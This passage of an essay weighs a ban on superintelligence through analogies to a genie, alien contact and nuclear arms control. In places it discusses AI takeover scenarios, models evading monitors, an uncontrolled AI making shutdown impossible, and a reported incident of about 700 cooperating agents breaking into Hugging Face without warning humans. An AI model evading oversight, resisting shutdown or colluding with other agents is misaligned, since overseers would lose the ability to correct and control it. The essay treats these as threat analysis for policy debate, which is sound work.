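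Opponents of a ban use the same irreversibility to argue that it is too late. This assumes that the knowledge needed to build superintelligence already exists and that others can acquire and use it cheaply. Neither assumption is obvious, since nobody has built superintelligence. Published papers and downloadable models have certainly made public how to build today's language models, but whether that knowledge is enough for superintelligence is disputed. Newport maintains in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create such a system. If so, the genie is still in the bottle, which would remove this objection to a ban but also much of the urgency for one.

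Gyges argues, in favour of the objection, that AI has nothing equivalent to uranium or smallpox samples, so physical controls would be less effective than in some other dangerous sciences, or at least very different. But only about five companies do frontier research, so a method can be public even though very few people can afford to use it.

The bottle argument would work for what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap, easy procedure that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. If someone published one, forbidding it would be nearly hopeless. Nielsen does not count even nuclear bombs as recipes for ruin, and a superintelligence that required a giant data centre would not be one either, though it might become one as algorithms improved. If, to use invented numbers, training the first superintelligence cost $100 billion and the cost halved every year,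 it would fall to about $100 million after ten years and $100,000 after twenty. A ban could then work for a decade and begin to fail. It would presumably last longer if it also restricted research into cheaper training.

The ease of copying knowledge is an argument for prevention as well as for fatalism. Nielsen thinks that if there were no defence against a recipe, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. The easier a discovery would be to copy, the more important it would be to act before anyone made it. The same is true of an AI system, because a thief could copy the finished model and run it for far less than it cost to train. The image of a genie that can't be put back in its bottle therefore fits the time after somebody has built a superintelligence better than the time before, when a ban would have to take effect.

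The tale behind the image ends with the genie back in the jar, which is not the ending people remember. As Wiener retells it, the fisherman flatters the genie into showing how so great a being could have fitted into so small a jar, claps the lid back on, and throws the jar into the sea. It would be unwise to count on fooling a superintelligence so easily. But governments have restrained some technologies after people knew how to use them. Whether they could restrain this one therefore depends on who has the chips, who can inspect them, and which governments would agree, and the genie story is not evidence about any of these.

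## The comparison with alien contact

An alien visitor is a closer match than a genie for the misaligned AI in MIRI's argument, because it would arrive with plans of its own rather than wait for orders. In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that a visit from aliens might go as Columbus's landing had gone for Native Americans, and advised people to avoid contact. Preposterous Universe's *Hawking* (2010) agreed that this "sounds about right". In 2014 Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Livio's *Intelligent Machines* (2015) noted that the two warnings together could imply that people should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines.

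### The message and the fast-thinking civilisation

In a 2014 article in The Independent, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek compared the arrival of advanced AI to alien contact. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, nobody sensible would reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". Yet they thought the world was treating AI in more or less this way, since few people outside a handful of nonprofit institutes were doing serious research on the risks.

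They wanted more research and did not propose a ban. Their story could not have supported a ban, because nobody on Earth can make the aliens stay away. The complaint about neglect is weaker now than in 2014, since governments and AI companies employ many people to work on safety. But the preparations must be finished in time, and the AI Security Institute wrote in December 2026 that alignment was still not solved.

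Yudkowsky used aliens for a different purpose in a March 2023 article for TIME. He asked readers to picture a hostile AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", which starts out confined to computers but does not stay there. He thought people were wrong to picture a bookish thinker that lives on the internet and sends ill-intentioned emails. At a million times human speed, the civilisation would have eleven and a half days of thinking time for each of our seconds, and about 19,000 years for each of our weeks. The nation of brilliant scientists that MIRI later described thinks a hundred times more slowly.

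In the same article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, mainly because he thought there was too little time to make superhuman AI safe. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, he thought making it safe at a superhuman level could easily take half as long, and nobody had a plan for getting it right at the first attempt. The comparison with an alien civilisation illustrates how badly a conflict would go for us, but it gives no reason to expect a conflict or to think that 30 years of preparation are necessary. A reader could therefore accept the comparison and still reject the moratorium.

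In Yudkowsky's earlier story *That Alien Message*, humanity is the fast thinker. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and people decode it, work out the physics of the beings behind it, and escape the simulated universe those beings run. The story shows how much a fast mind might learn from very little data. In a discussion of the animated version, one commenter agreed that the story is a poor analogy for AI risk but still found it useful for seeing why a misaligned AI far beyond human ability would be an existential problem.

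### Thirty aliens with an IQ of 300

In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight offered a much plainer version in a post called *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*. In the post, a ship is on its way to Earth carrying 30 aliens, each with an IQ of 300. They breed about as fast as people do and bring no technology better than ours, and no more ships will follow.

Set out in premises, the argument is as follows.

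1. If aliens with an IQ of 300 were about to land, people would have good reason to worry, even without knowing what the aliens planned.
2. AI with an IQ of 300 might arrive in the next few decades.
3. Nobody knows what such an AI would be like, so people have no better reason to trust it than to trust the aliens.
4. So people have good reason to worry about AI.

Dynomight meant this argument to replace a longer one, in which AI abilities rise suddenly, alignment proves difficult, and the AI pursues dangerous subgoals that give it a decisive advantage over humanity. A sceptic can reject any of those steps. The shorter argument doesn't depend on a detailed account of how the harm would happen. Few people would be reassured to hear that the aliens were harmless because nobody could explain exactly how 30 of them would hurt us.

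Chess partly supports this. A ten-year-old who plays the program Stockfish, one of Yudkowsky's examples in TIME, can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. But the child knows that Stockfish plays to win. Nobody knows whether the aliens would try to defeat us, so Dynomight can conclude only that their arrival is worrying, not that we would lose.

Many readers did not find the alien scenario worrying. In a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, one commenter thought 30 aliens without superior technology posed no threat to civilisation. Another reader, replying directly to Dynomight, thought the first two hundred years would probably be fine, but that the risk would rise as the alien population approached 100,000. If the population grew by 2% a year, it would take about four centuries to reach that size. A company can make 100,000 copies of an AI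 model as soon as it has the chips to run them, so in this respect the aliens are less alarming than AI.

When a reader suggested adding faster reproduction to the story, Dynomight replied that it would be more concerning but would also give people more to dispute, such as whether physical limits on computing would stop an AI from multiplying. Leaving this out is reasonable for someone who wants the fewest possible assumptions, but it means readers are judging a much milder threat than the one in the longer argument.

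Other commenters suggested ways 30 aliens could gain power anyway. Somebody rich might find the aliens useful and clone them on an industrial scale. Or the aliens might prove very good at business and chip design, and be running a large computer company within ten years. Both suggestions add back some of the detail that Dynomight had removed, and people seem to need such detail before they can decide how worried to be.

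The number 300 is shorthand for "far cleverer than anyone", not a literal score. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above average. Fewer than one person in 10^40 would reach it, and no test could measure it. Readers who doubt, as Kaplan does, that intelligence fits on one scale can read the number as a list of separate skills.

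A more serious weakness is that the argument gives no mechanism, which makes it hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they want to engage with their critics but can't find a standard argument to answer. Dynomight's argument is short enough to answer, but evidence about how AI systems behave affects it only through the third premise, by showing that people know more about AI than they would about aliens. The argument also doesn't indicate what to prepare for. Dynomight thinks the risk justifies spending significant resources but is unsure how to use them, and says that the minimal argument does not imply this spending. Anyone defending a particular policy must separately compare risk with reward.

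### What contact between human societies shows

The first premise feels obvious largely because of history. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010), people commonly expect alien contact to bring either devastation, as has often happened when human cultures with very different technologies met, or a benign exchange of knowledge. The geographer Jared Diamond, quoted in Daily Maverick (2024), thinks aliens might kill, infect, dissect or enslave us, as we have done to unfamiliar humans, chimpanzees and gorillas.

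The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how a small group can overcome a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with around 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. He had steel, guns and horses, but tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule also helped him, as did a smallpox epidemic that struck the city before the final siege. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Cortés was not more intelligent than the Aztecs and an AI would not carry disease, although it might help somebody make a pathogen. The allies are the more troubling part of the precedent, because an AI could also gain a great deal by helping one side in a human conflict.

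Better technology has not always allowed newcomers to take over. The Norse who reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago had iron weapons, which the local people lacked, yet they soon left, according to the sagas because the inhabitants attacked them. Japan was far weaker than the United States when American warships arrived in 1853. It had to accept unequal treaties, but it stayed independent and became an industrial power within about fifty years. Its leaders had time to learn because the Americans were more interested in trade and ports than in taking over the country.

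Motives matter at least as much as power. Conquerors usually wanted land, gold or labour. An AI might have no use for gold, but under the argument from loss of control, it would want resources for almost any aim. A visitor can also cause a catastrophe without being hostile. Much of the harm after 1492 came from diseases that the newcomers brought unintentionally.

All these people belonged to one species, so the only evidence about a gap in intelligence itself is how humans have treated other animals. Joe Carlsmith uses this evidence in what he calls the "second species" argument. The argument is that if AI systems would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, that is scary, just as chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Carlsmith likes the intuition but admits that the logic is "very far from airtight". Chimpanzees did not choose what humans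 would want, and could not have examined early humans for signs of trouble.

### The dispute over messages to the stars

People have already debated restricting an activity because of what unknown intelligences might do. In 1974 astronomers sent a short message from the Arecibo radio telescope towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. Since then, others have wanted to send messages to much nearer stars. In February 2015 a group of scientists and technologists, including the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin and Elon Musk, signed a statement that nobody should send such messages before a worldwide discussion. Their position resembles the call to prohibit superintelligence until there is public buy-in.

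Supporters of restraint can make their case without showing that hostile aliens exist, because a signal cannot be recalled, the possible harm would fall on everybody, and the senders would be a few people with a powerful transmitter and no authorisation. Their opponents answer that it is too late for secrecy. Skeptic observes that episodes of *I Love Lucy* and our signals to distant spacecraft are already travelling through space, and that aliens would probably not understand a message anyway. The psychologist Douglas Vakoch has argued that silence may itself be a mistake. According to a summary in The Space Review, he suggests that other civilisations may be quiet out of respect, waiting for a species to announce that it wants to talk, and proposes broadcasting an invitation.

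The point about television is weaker than it sounds, because leaked broadcasts are far fainter than a focused beam. A deliberate message could reveal us to aliens who would never have noticed the leak. Vakoch's suggestion and the hostile visitors are both possible, but nobody has any evidence for either. Neither side can put a reliable probability on its case, so the dispute is mostly about which side has to justify itself.

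Researchers can listen for alien signals without revealing Earth's position. Hawking, despite his warning, took part in one such project, Breakthrough Listen (Lineweaver 2016). A companion project, Breakthrough Message, offered a $1 million prize pool for designing messages, but according to File 770 its leaders had not committed to sending any. AI researchers can't separate study from exposure to danger as easily, because they may have to build a powerful system to study it.

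The restraint failed in 2017, when Vakoch's organisation, METI International, sent a message to a star about 12 light years away. A reply could arrive in the early 2040s. No law prohibited the message, so this shows only that an appeal without enforcement failed to stop people who disagreed with it. Still, it is a discouraging example for voluntary restraint on AI, because companies and patients may lose a great deal if nobody builds superintelligence, whereas hardly anyone loses money or dies because astronomers stay silent.

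The economist Wim Naudé recommends accelerating our own AI development as a precaution against aliens. He argues that any advanced extraterrestrial civilisation we meet will probably be an artificial intelligence and a threat to our existence. His recommendation would make sense only if such aliens were likely to arrive soon enough for our AI to matter, and if our AI were less dangerous to us than they are.

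### How AI differs from a visitor

Alien contact would begin on a particular day, whereas people have already met many generations of AI, each somewhat more capable than the last. The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, stresses this in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He writes that innovation consists mostly of many small gains, and that people predicted decades ahead when computers would beat them at chess. He also thought then that AI was at least decades from being able to replace people in most of their job tasks. That forecast looks much less reliable after the acceleration that METR measured in 2026, but his general point still holds because even fast progress arrives as a series of models.

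Gradual contact with AI gives people practice, but it also gives them time to become dependent. One participant in the discussion on frontpage pointed out that if AI runs the electricity supply and distribution, switching it off could kill people. Another thought a program was easier to terminate than an alien. The reply was that OpenAI could not even get rid of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that model in August 2025 and restored it within days because users wanted it back, though it later retired it. GPT-4o had done nothing to protect itself, but the episode shows that people may resist a shutdown on an AI's behalf long before any AI can resist one itself.

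Developers can also test and alter an AI before releasing it, which nobody could do with the occupants of a spaceship. This advantage may shrink as models get better at evading their monitors.

The word "aliens" also makes it easy to assume that all AIs would be on one side. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about Hanson compared AIs to clever people, who could in principle gang up on everyone else but do not, because they have little else in common. A conspiracy of AIs would have to recruit members, and each new recruit might expose it. If 700 independent agents each had a 1% chance of reporting a plan, the chance that none did would be less than one in a thousand.

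The word "independent" matters here because copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same situation. The 700 or so agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated, and none is known to have warned a human. They were not plotting against humanity, so the incident does not refute the commenter, but it makes it hard to rely on AI agents to report one another unless they are trained to.

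### Descendants instead of invaders

Hanson's main objection is that AIs will not be aliens. He defines a person's "genes" broadly, as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and holds that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies, such as a liking for friendship, music, law and liberty, and AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on. Hanson concludes that AIs are literally our descendants and that an instinct to fight one's descendants because they seem strange is an evolutionary mistake.

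He compares fear of AI with a proposal to keep everyone on Earth, in case people who settle in space one day outnumber and kill those who stay behind. Before any space people exist, it makes no sense to take Earth's side against them, since they would be our descendants too.

Several critics reject the idea that AIs would be our descendants. On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias asked whether people would be content if a single family from another culture produced all of Earth's future inhabitants, since almost everyone else would then have no descendants. What natural selection favours also does not settle what people ought to want. Someone who thinks, as Matthew Barnett does, that replacing humanity need not be the end of value might welcome AI heirs, but parents do not usually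 expect their heirs to push them aside while they are still alive.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have values relevantly like ours because developers will train them to fit into the human economy. An employee may fit into a firm without sharing its owner's aims. Hanson also expects law and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts that these would still protect humans if AIs held most of the hard power.

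Even an AI with entirely human motives might not be safe. The evidence behind the fear of aliens, from Columbus to Diamond's gorillas, all comes from human behavior. In 1835 about 900 Māori landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, home of the Moriori, who had renounced war. Although the two peoples shared Polynesian ancestry, the Māori killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved most of the rest. Training on human writing makes AI less mysterious than an alien, but it reduces the danger only if developers can select the better human motives and make them last.

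Hanson is more persuasive about the emotions involved. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he writes that our fears "expand to fill the vacuum" left by our ignorance of future AI. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers that the AI would probably be hostile from Dynomight's third premise, that nobody knows what it would be like. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people mostly fear change itself, and notes that anyone who fears AIs more than future humans must think human descendants far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations. A reader replied that he and many friends welcome new technology in general but fear superhuman AI, because humans have eliminated many less intelligent species.

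Human values have changed greatly since ancient Greece. Hanson's comparison raises the uncomfortable possibility that, even without AI, they will change so much again that our descendants' world would horrify us. Carlsmith grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks it would be a reason to steer the future more, not to worry less about AI. He also shares some of Hanson's discomfort with one generation trying to control the values of all later ones. A permanent ban would be an extreme case of such control, while a conditional ban would leave the choice to people who knew more.

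### From preparing to refusing

The most important difference from the 2014 message is that humanity can choose not to build superintelligence, whereas the aliens were coming anyway. This makes refusal easier to justify. Suppose the aliens had written that they would come only if somebody on Earth built them a landing site. Most people would want to know a lot about them before anyone started building. MIRI takes the same view of superintelligence, and asks that nobody build it until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

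The danger alone does not show that people should refuse the visit. The aliens might be able to cure most diseases, and preparation might be enough to make the visit safe. People could also invite a few of the weaker aliens first and learn from them, which is roughly how gradual AI development works. Someone who wants a ban has to argue, as Yudkowsky did in 2023, that adequate preparation would take longer than the time available, or that practice with weak visitors would not prepare us for strong ones. Dynomight's argument cannot help make that case, because Dynomight deliberately left out everything that would show how long preparation takes.

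The choice also belongs more to humanity than to any one country. If five governments could each build a landing site, one that refused would still get the aliens and might miss out on whatever they gave their hosts. Yudkowsky reported that many AI researchers reason this way about their own jobs, thinking that others would carry on if they quit, so they might as well continue. Whether governments could escape this trap depends on inspection, trust and force, and stories about aliens provide no evidence about those. BusinessWorld's April 2023 column *The aliens have landed, and we created them* used the image in its headline, but it judged whether Yudkowsky's moratorium could work by looking at the record of nuclear and biological weapons.

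## The comparison with nuclear weapons

People use the comparison with nuclear weapons to make three different arguments. Some argue that superintelligence is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Others argue that governments could control superintelligence, because they have controlled nuclear weapons. Still others argue that any country able to build superintelligence has to race, because the first to build it would gain a decisive advantage, as they think the first nuclear power did.

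*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The studies use quite different parts of that history, from the physicists' early warnings to the liability rules for nuclear power stations. Hatz argues that comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That is a sensible reason to study the history, but it doesn't support citing the bomb as proof that a ban would work.

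### Four attempts to control the bomb

Four agreements matter most for the comparison, and they differ in whom they bind as well as in what they forbid.

| Agreement | What it forbids | Who has to obey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | National control of bombs and of the plants that could make them | Every country | Never adopted |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests anywhere except underground | Its members | In force, without France or China |
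| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acquiring nuclear weapons | Members that had not tested one by the end of 1966 | In force, with nearly every country |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Having, making, testing or using nuclear weapons | Its members | In force, without any nuclear-armed state |

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that a new international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority's members would punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and inspections arranged later. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

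The studies that Hatz reviews attribute the failure of Baruch's plan to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. A ban on superintelligence would avoid the worst of this problem, because no country has a superintelligence to surrender. But American companies lead in AI below that level, so China might see a rule that stopped everyone just short of superintelligence as an attempt to cement that lead, much as Stalin saw Baruch's plan.

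The test ban of 1963 succeeded because it was less ambitious than a complete ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that early that year the Americans and Soviets disagreed about a complete ban over how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, which might have been an earthquake or a hidden explosion. The Americans wanted seven visits a year and the Soviets would accept three at most. They never closed the gap, so in August they agreed to ban only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. Fallout dropped sharply, but well over half of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty, most of them underground.

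Governments trying to restrict AI could easily repeat this compromise. They might agree to limit very large data centres, which are hard to hide, but not research on better algorithms, which is easy to hide and might matter just as much.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Those without them promised not to get any and to accept inspections, and in return they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons and had only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

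Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly keep track of nuclear material. They measure it, compare the results with a country's records, and use seals and cameras to notice in time if enough for a bomb goes missing. They define enough as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The method works best at places a country has declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and inspectors learned how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then gained wider powers, but only in countries that agree to them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb three years later.

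In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021, but every country with nuclear weapons has stayed out, so it has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less respectable.

### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that an American president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that nine have them now and that arms control agreements built over decades have collapsed. South Africa made six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

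It is hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy was warning of what might happen if nobody acted, rather than making a careful forecast. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. Still, nine nuclear-armed states is far fewer than the 25 Kennedy mentioned, and inspections and export controls probably explain part of the difference.

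The treaty achieved this by limiting who may have nuclear weapons, not by banning them for everyone. The Baruch Plan and the 2017 treaty, which came closest to a universal ban, have not disarmed any nuclear power. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a universal ban on superintelligence less strongly than campaigners often suggest.

The standard of success differs too. A treaty that lets a few extra countries get the bomb has partly failed, but the world can survive that. If supporters of a ban are right about loss of control, a single superintelligence might be enough for catastrophe. Suppose that 20 countries could build one, and a treaty would stop each with 95% probability, independently of the others. On average, only one country would build one anyway, which would be a fairly good result for a nuclear treaty. But the chance that no country did would be only 36% (0.95^20). With three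 capable countries it would be 86%, so supporters have a good reason to act while few countries can build one.

Miotti uses the nuclear precedent to argue that a ban is politically possible. He proposes an agreement based on "trust but verify", in which members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter outsiders from building superintelligence. He concedes that relations with China are tense and that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation. But he writes that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945.

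The history of nuclear treaties shows that bitter rivals can agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War. The absence of nuclear war is much weaker evidence that a ban on building superintelligence would work, because 23 years of it came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and because countries refrained only from using nuclear weapons. They went on building them, and had more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. A country can own a nuclear weapon for decades without using it, but under the argument from loss of control, building a superintelligence is itself dangerous.

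Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, also wants governments to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to AI, so that people remain accountable for it. This is a more modest use of the precedent, since governments can allow a technology and still hold people accountable for it.

### Whether the danger is comparable

Few people dispute that nuclear weapons are terrible, because the bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 destroyed both cities and killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. The danger from superintelligence is a forecast, and several studies in Hatz's review note that there is no agreement about it like the one that followed Hiroshima. This makes a ban harder to negotiate, but it is less informative about how large the danger is, because the danger from the bomb was also a forecast until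 the first test in July 1945.

Experts disagreed about that forecast as well. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum explaining that a uranium bomb was possible and that nothing could withstand it. They estimated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough. That was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but their conclusion was right. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff and a former physics teacher, said he was speaking as an expert in explosives when he predicted that the bomb would never go off.

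The physicists had a theory they could calculate with. During the war, some of them worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing more heat and igniting the atmosphere. That could happen only if the burning nitrogen released energy faster than it lost energy as radiation. They calculated that it would lose energy faster, so the reaction would die out. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, though other participants disputed this account.

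Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, because no equation connects the way developers train a model with the aims it will have. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, treats an estimate such as a 10% risk from AI as a measure of someone's confidence. Even good theory can fail. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not add to the explosion. This history should make people equally wary of confident forecasts that AI is safe or that it will kill everyone.

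Browne and Miotti argue that a superintelligence would be an agent, not a tool. If so, it would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that respect, but a ban could also be more appealing. Governments wanted nuclear weapons because they could control them, and they have much less reason to want a system they couldn't control.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that comparing AI with nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, the long cooling of the climate that smoke from burning cities might cause. This comparison fits gradual harms, such as growing dependence on systems that nobody understands, better than it fits a sudden takeover. Governments might respond badly if they prepared only for a single dramatic event.

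The comparison also understates the danger MIRI sees. A nuclear war might kill billions, mostly through hunger, but few researchers expect it to kill everyone, as MIRI expects superintelligence to do. Nuclear weapons show that people can build something able to wreck civilisation and that some experts can recognise this in advance. Whether superintelligence is also able to wreck civilisation depends on how AI systems acquire their aims, and nuclear history provides no evidence about that.

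### Whether equal danger would justify a ban

Even if superintelligence were as dangerous as nuclear weapons, it would not follow that governments should ban it, because they disagree about whether to ban nuclear weapons. The usual argument for keeping nuclear weapons is that a country will not attack if it expects nuclear retaliation. Roberto Tallarita, who wrote in November 2026 about the scientists who built the bomb, thinks this deterrence has plausibly reduced the risk of another world war.

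This defence does not apply to a superintelligence that nobody controls, because its owner could not use it to threaten anyone without also being in danger from it. This difference makes the case for banning superintelligence stronger than the case for banning the bomb, but only if control would fail. If a country could keep its superintelligence obedient, the argument from deterrence would apply again, and leaving such a weapon to rivals might seem reckless.

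The benefits also differ. Hardly anyone loses medicine or income because their country has no nuclear weapons, while superintelligence might cure diseases and make people far richer. So the nuclear comparison supports a ban fairly well if superintelligence cannot be controlled, but poorly if it can.

### Uranium, chips and code

A uranium bomb usually needs uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, a rare isotope that makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. A country that wants such a bomb therefore has to build a large enrichment plant. Training the most advanced AI also requires scarce equipment. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply, and that most of the best designs come from one American company, Nvidia. In that respect, the supply of chips is easier to control than the supply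 of uranium, which many countries mine.

Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, note that chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no real nuclear parallel. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to find uranium. The laws of physics also fix roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas Miotti accepts that the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years. The nuclear precedent therefore supports controlling chips before anyone builds a superintelligence, but gives little reason to expect that copies of it could be controlled afterwards.

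Some researchers are optimistic about checking compliance. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied nuclear inspections and argued that checking compliance for AI could become no harder than the problems inspectors have already dealt with, provided governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Others doubt that inspectors could keep up with software that changes so fast.

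### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

Nuclear bombs don't supply civilian energy, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty could forbid them while promising access to reactors. Inspectors can usually tell the two uses apart, since most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%. AI has no such obvious dividing line. The same chips, methods and staff might produce a system that designs medicines and one that could escape control, and these might be the same system.

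This makes AI harder to ban, because a prohibition must either stop something people want or risk stopping too little. Supporters can reply that they would prohibit only superintelligence and allow useful, weaker systems, much as the treaty allowed reactors. O'Keefe has proposed a version of this bargain called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. According to Hatz, participating states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed out. The bargain seems fair in principle, but it needs a boundary that inspectors can measure. Uranium enrichment provided one for nuclear technology, but AI has so far lacked an equivalent.

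AI's general usefulness also makes it more dangerous, because companies release it to the public. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* critique of the nuclear analogy, in which two experts wrote that the nuclear world "holds no comparable analog" to such a release. Governments guard their warheads, whereas an AI company may give millions of people a system they can adapt to purposes the company never considered, including attacking power grids or designing a pathogen.

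The *Foreign Affairs* critique is right about how far the technology spreads, and that is a reason not to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only certain states to have nuclear weapons. The spread matters less for a ban on superintelligence, because a system must be built before anyone can release it. If a company did build one and lost control of it, the disaster might happen inside the company before any release.

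### Governments, companies and the authority to decide

The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, was an American government programme that cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Private companies now develop the most advanced AI. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that these companies increasingly rival states in power and reach, and that they hold most of the knowledge about what their models can and cannot do.

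A government can regulate a company more easily than it can disarm another government. Courts can fine a company, and in an extreme case the police can close its offices, but no court can take warheads away from Russia. But AI companies have investors and customers who would lose a great deal from a ban, and officials who want to restrict AI depend on the companies for expertise. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that with both AI and nuclear weapons, the harder and more urgent work is to govern the technology at home before aiming for international frameworks. That order makes sense for safety rules, but a domestic ban on superintelligence would not be enough, because a country that stopped its own companies would still be exposed to the risks from companies elsewhere.

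Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is most useful for showing how much power a few people have. An American president can, without anyone else's agreement, order a nuclear launch that could kill millions of people in half an hour. The head of an AI company cannot do that, but can decide to release a model that others may later use to do enormous harm. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch first, most Americans are uncomfortable with leaving the decision to one person, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make it.

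The natural remedy for this problem is to require someone else's approval. For AI, that means a licensing authority, or perhaps independent directors who can stop a release. The objection to one person deciding does not justify a ban, because it would disappear if enough people shared the decision. The remedy also works better for release than for development, since according to the argument from loss of control, a company might take the fatal step during training, before its head had to decide whether to release the system.

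Gibbons also examines the comparison between nuclear safety and AI safety. The civilian nuclear industry is the better model. According to Hatz's review, Wasil and colleagues recommend "affirmative safety", under which a developer has to show that certain risks are below limits set in advance, as reactor builders must. Military nuclear safety has a more alarming record and has depended partly on luck. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single switch may have been all that prevented one of them from exploding.

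### Deterrence without a balance

Countries with nuclear weapons deter one another because each has cities to lose and each would know, or could soon find out, who had attacked. An AI system that nobody controls would have no cities to lose. It might respond to a threat to shut it down, but it would also have every reason to make that threat impossible to carry out. Deterrence is the fallback when nuclear disarmament fails, but it is therefore unlikely to work if control of superintelligence fails. Without that fallback, superintelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and prevention is more valuable.

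Even without a treaty, countries could try to deter each other from building superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and this threat might stop states from trying. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* cites history in support, arguing that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly was destabilising but eventually gave way to a stable balance. A mutual fear of sabotage might also make a treaty easier to sign.

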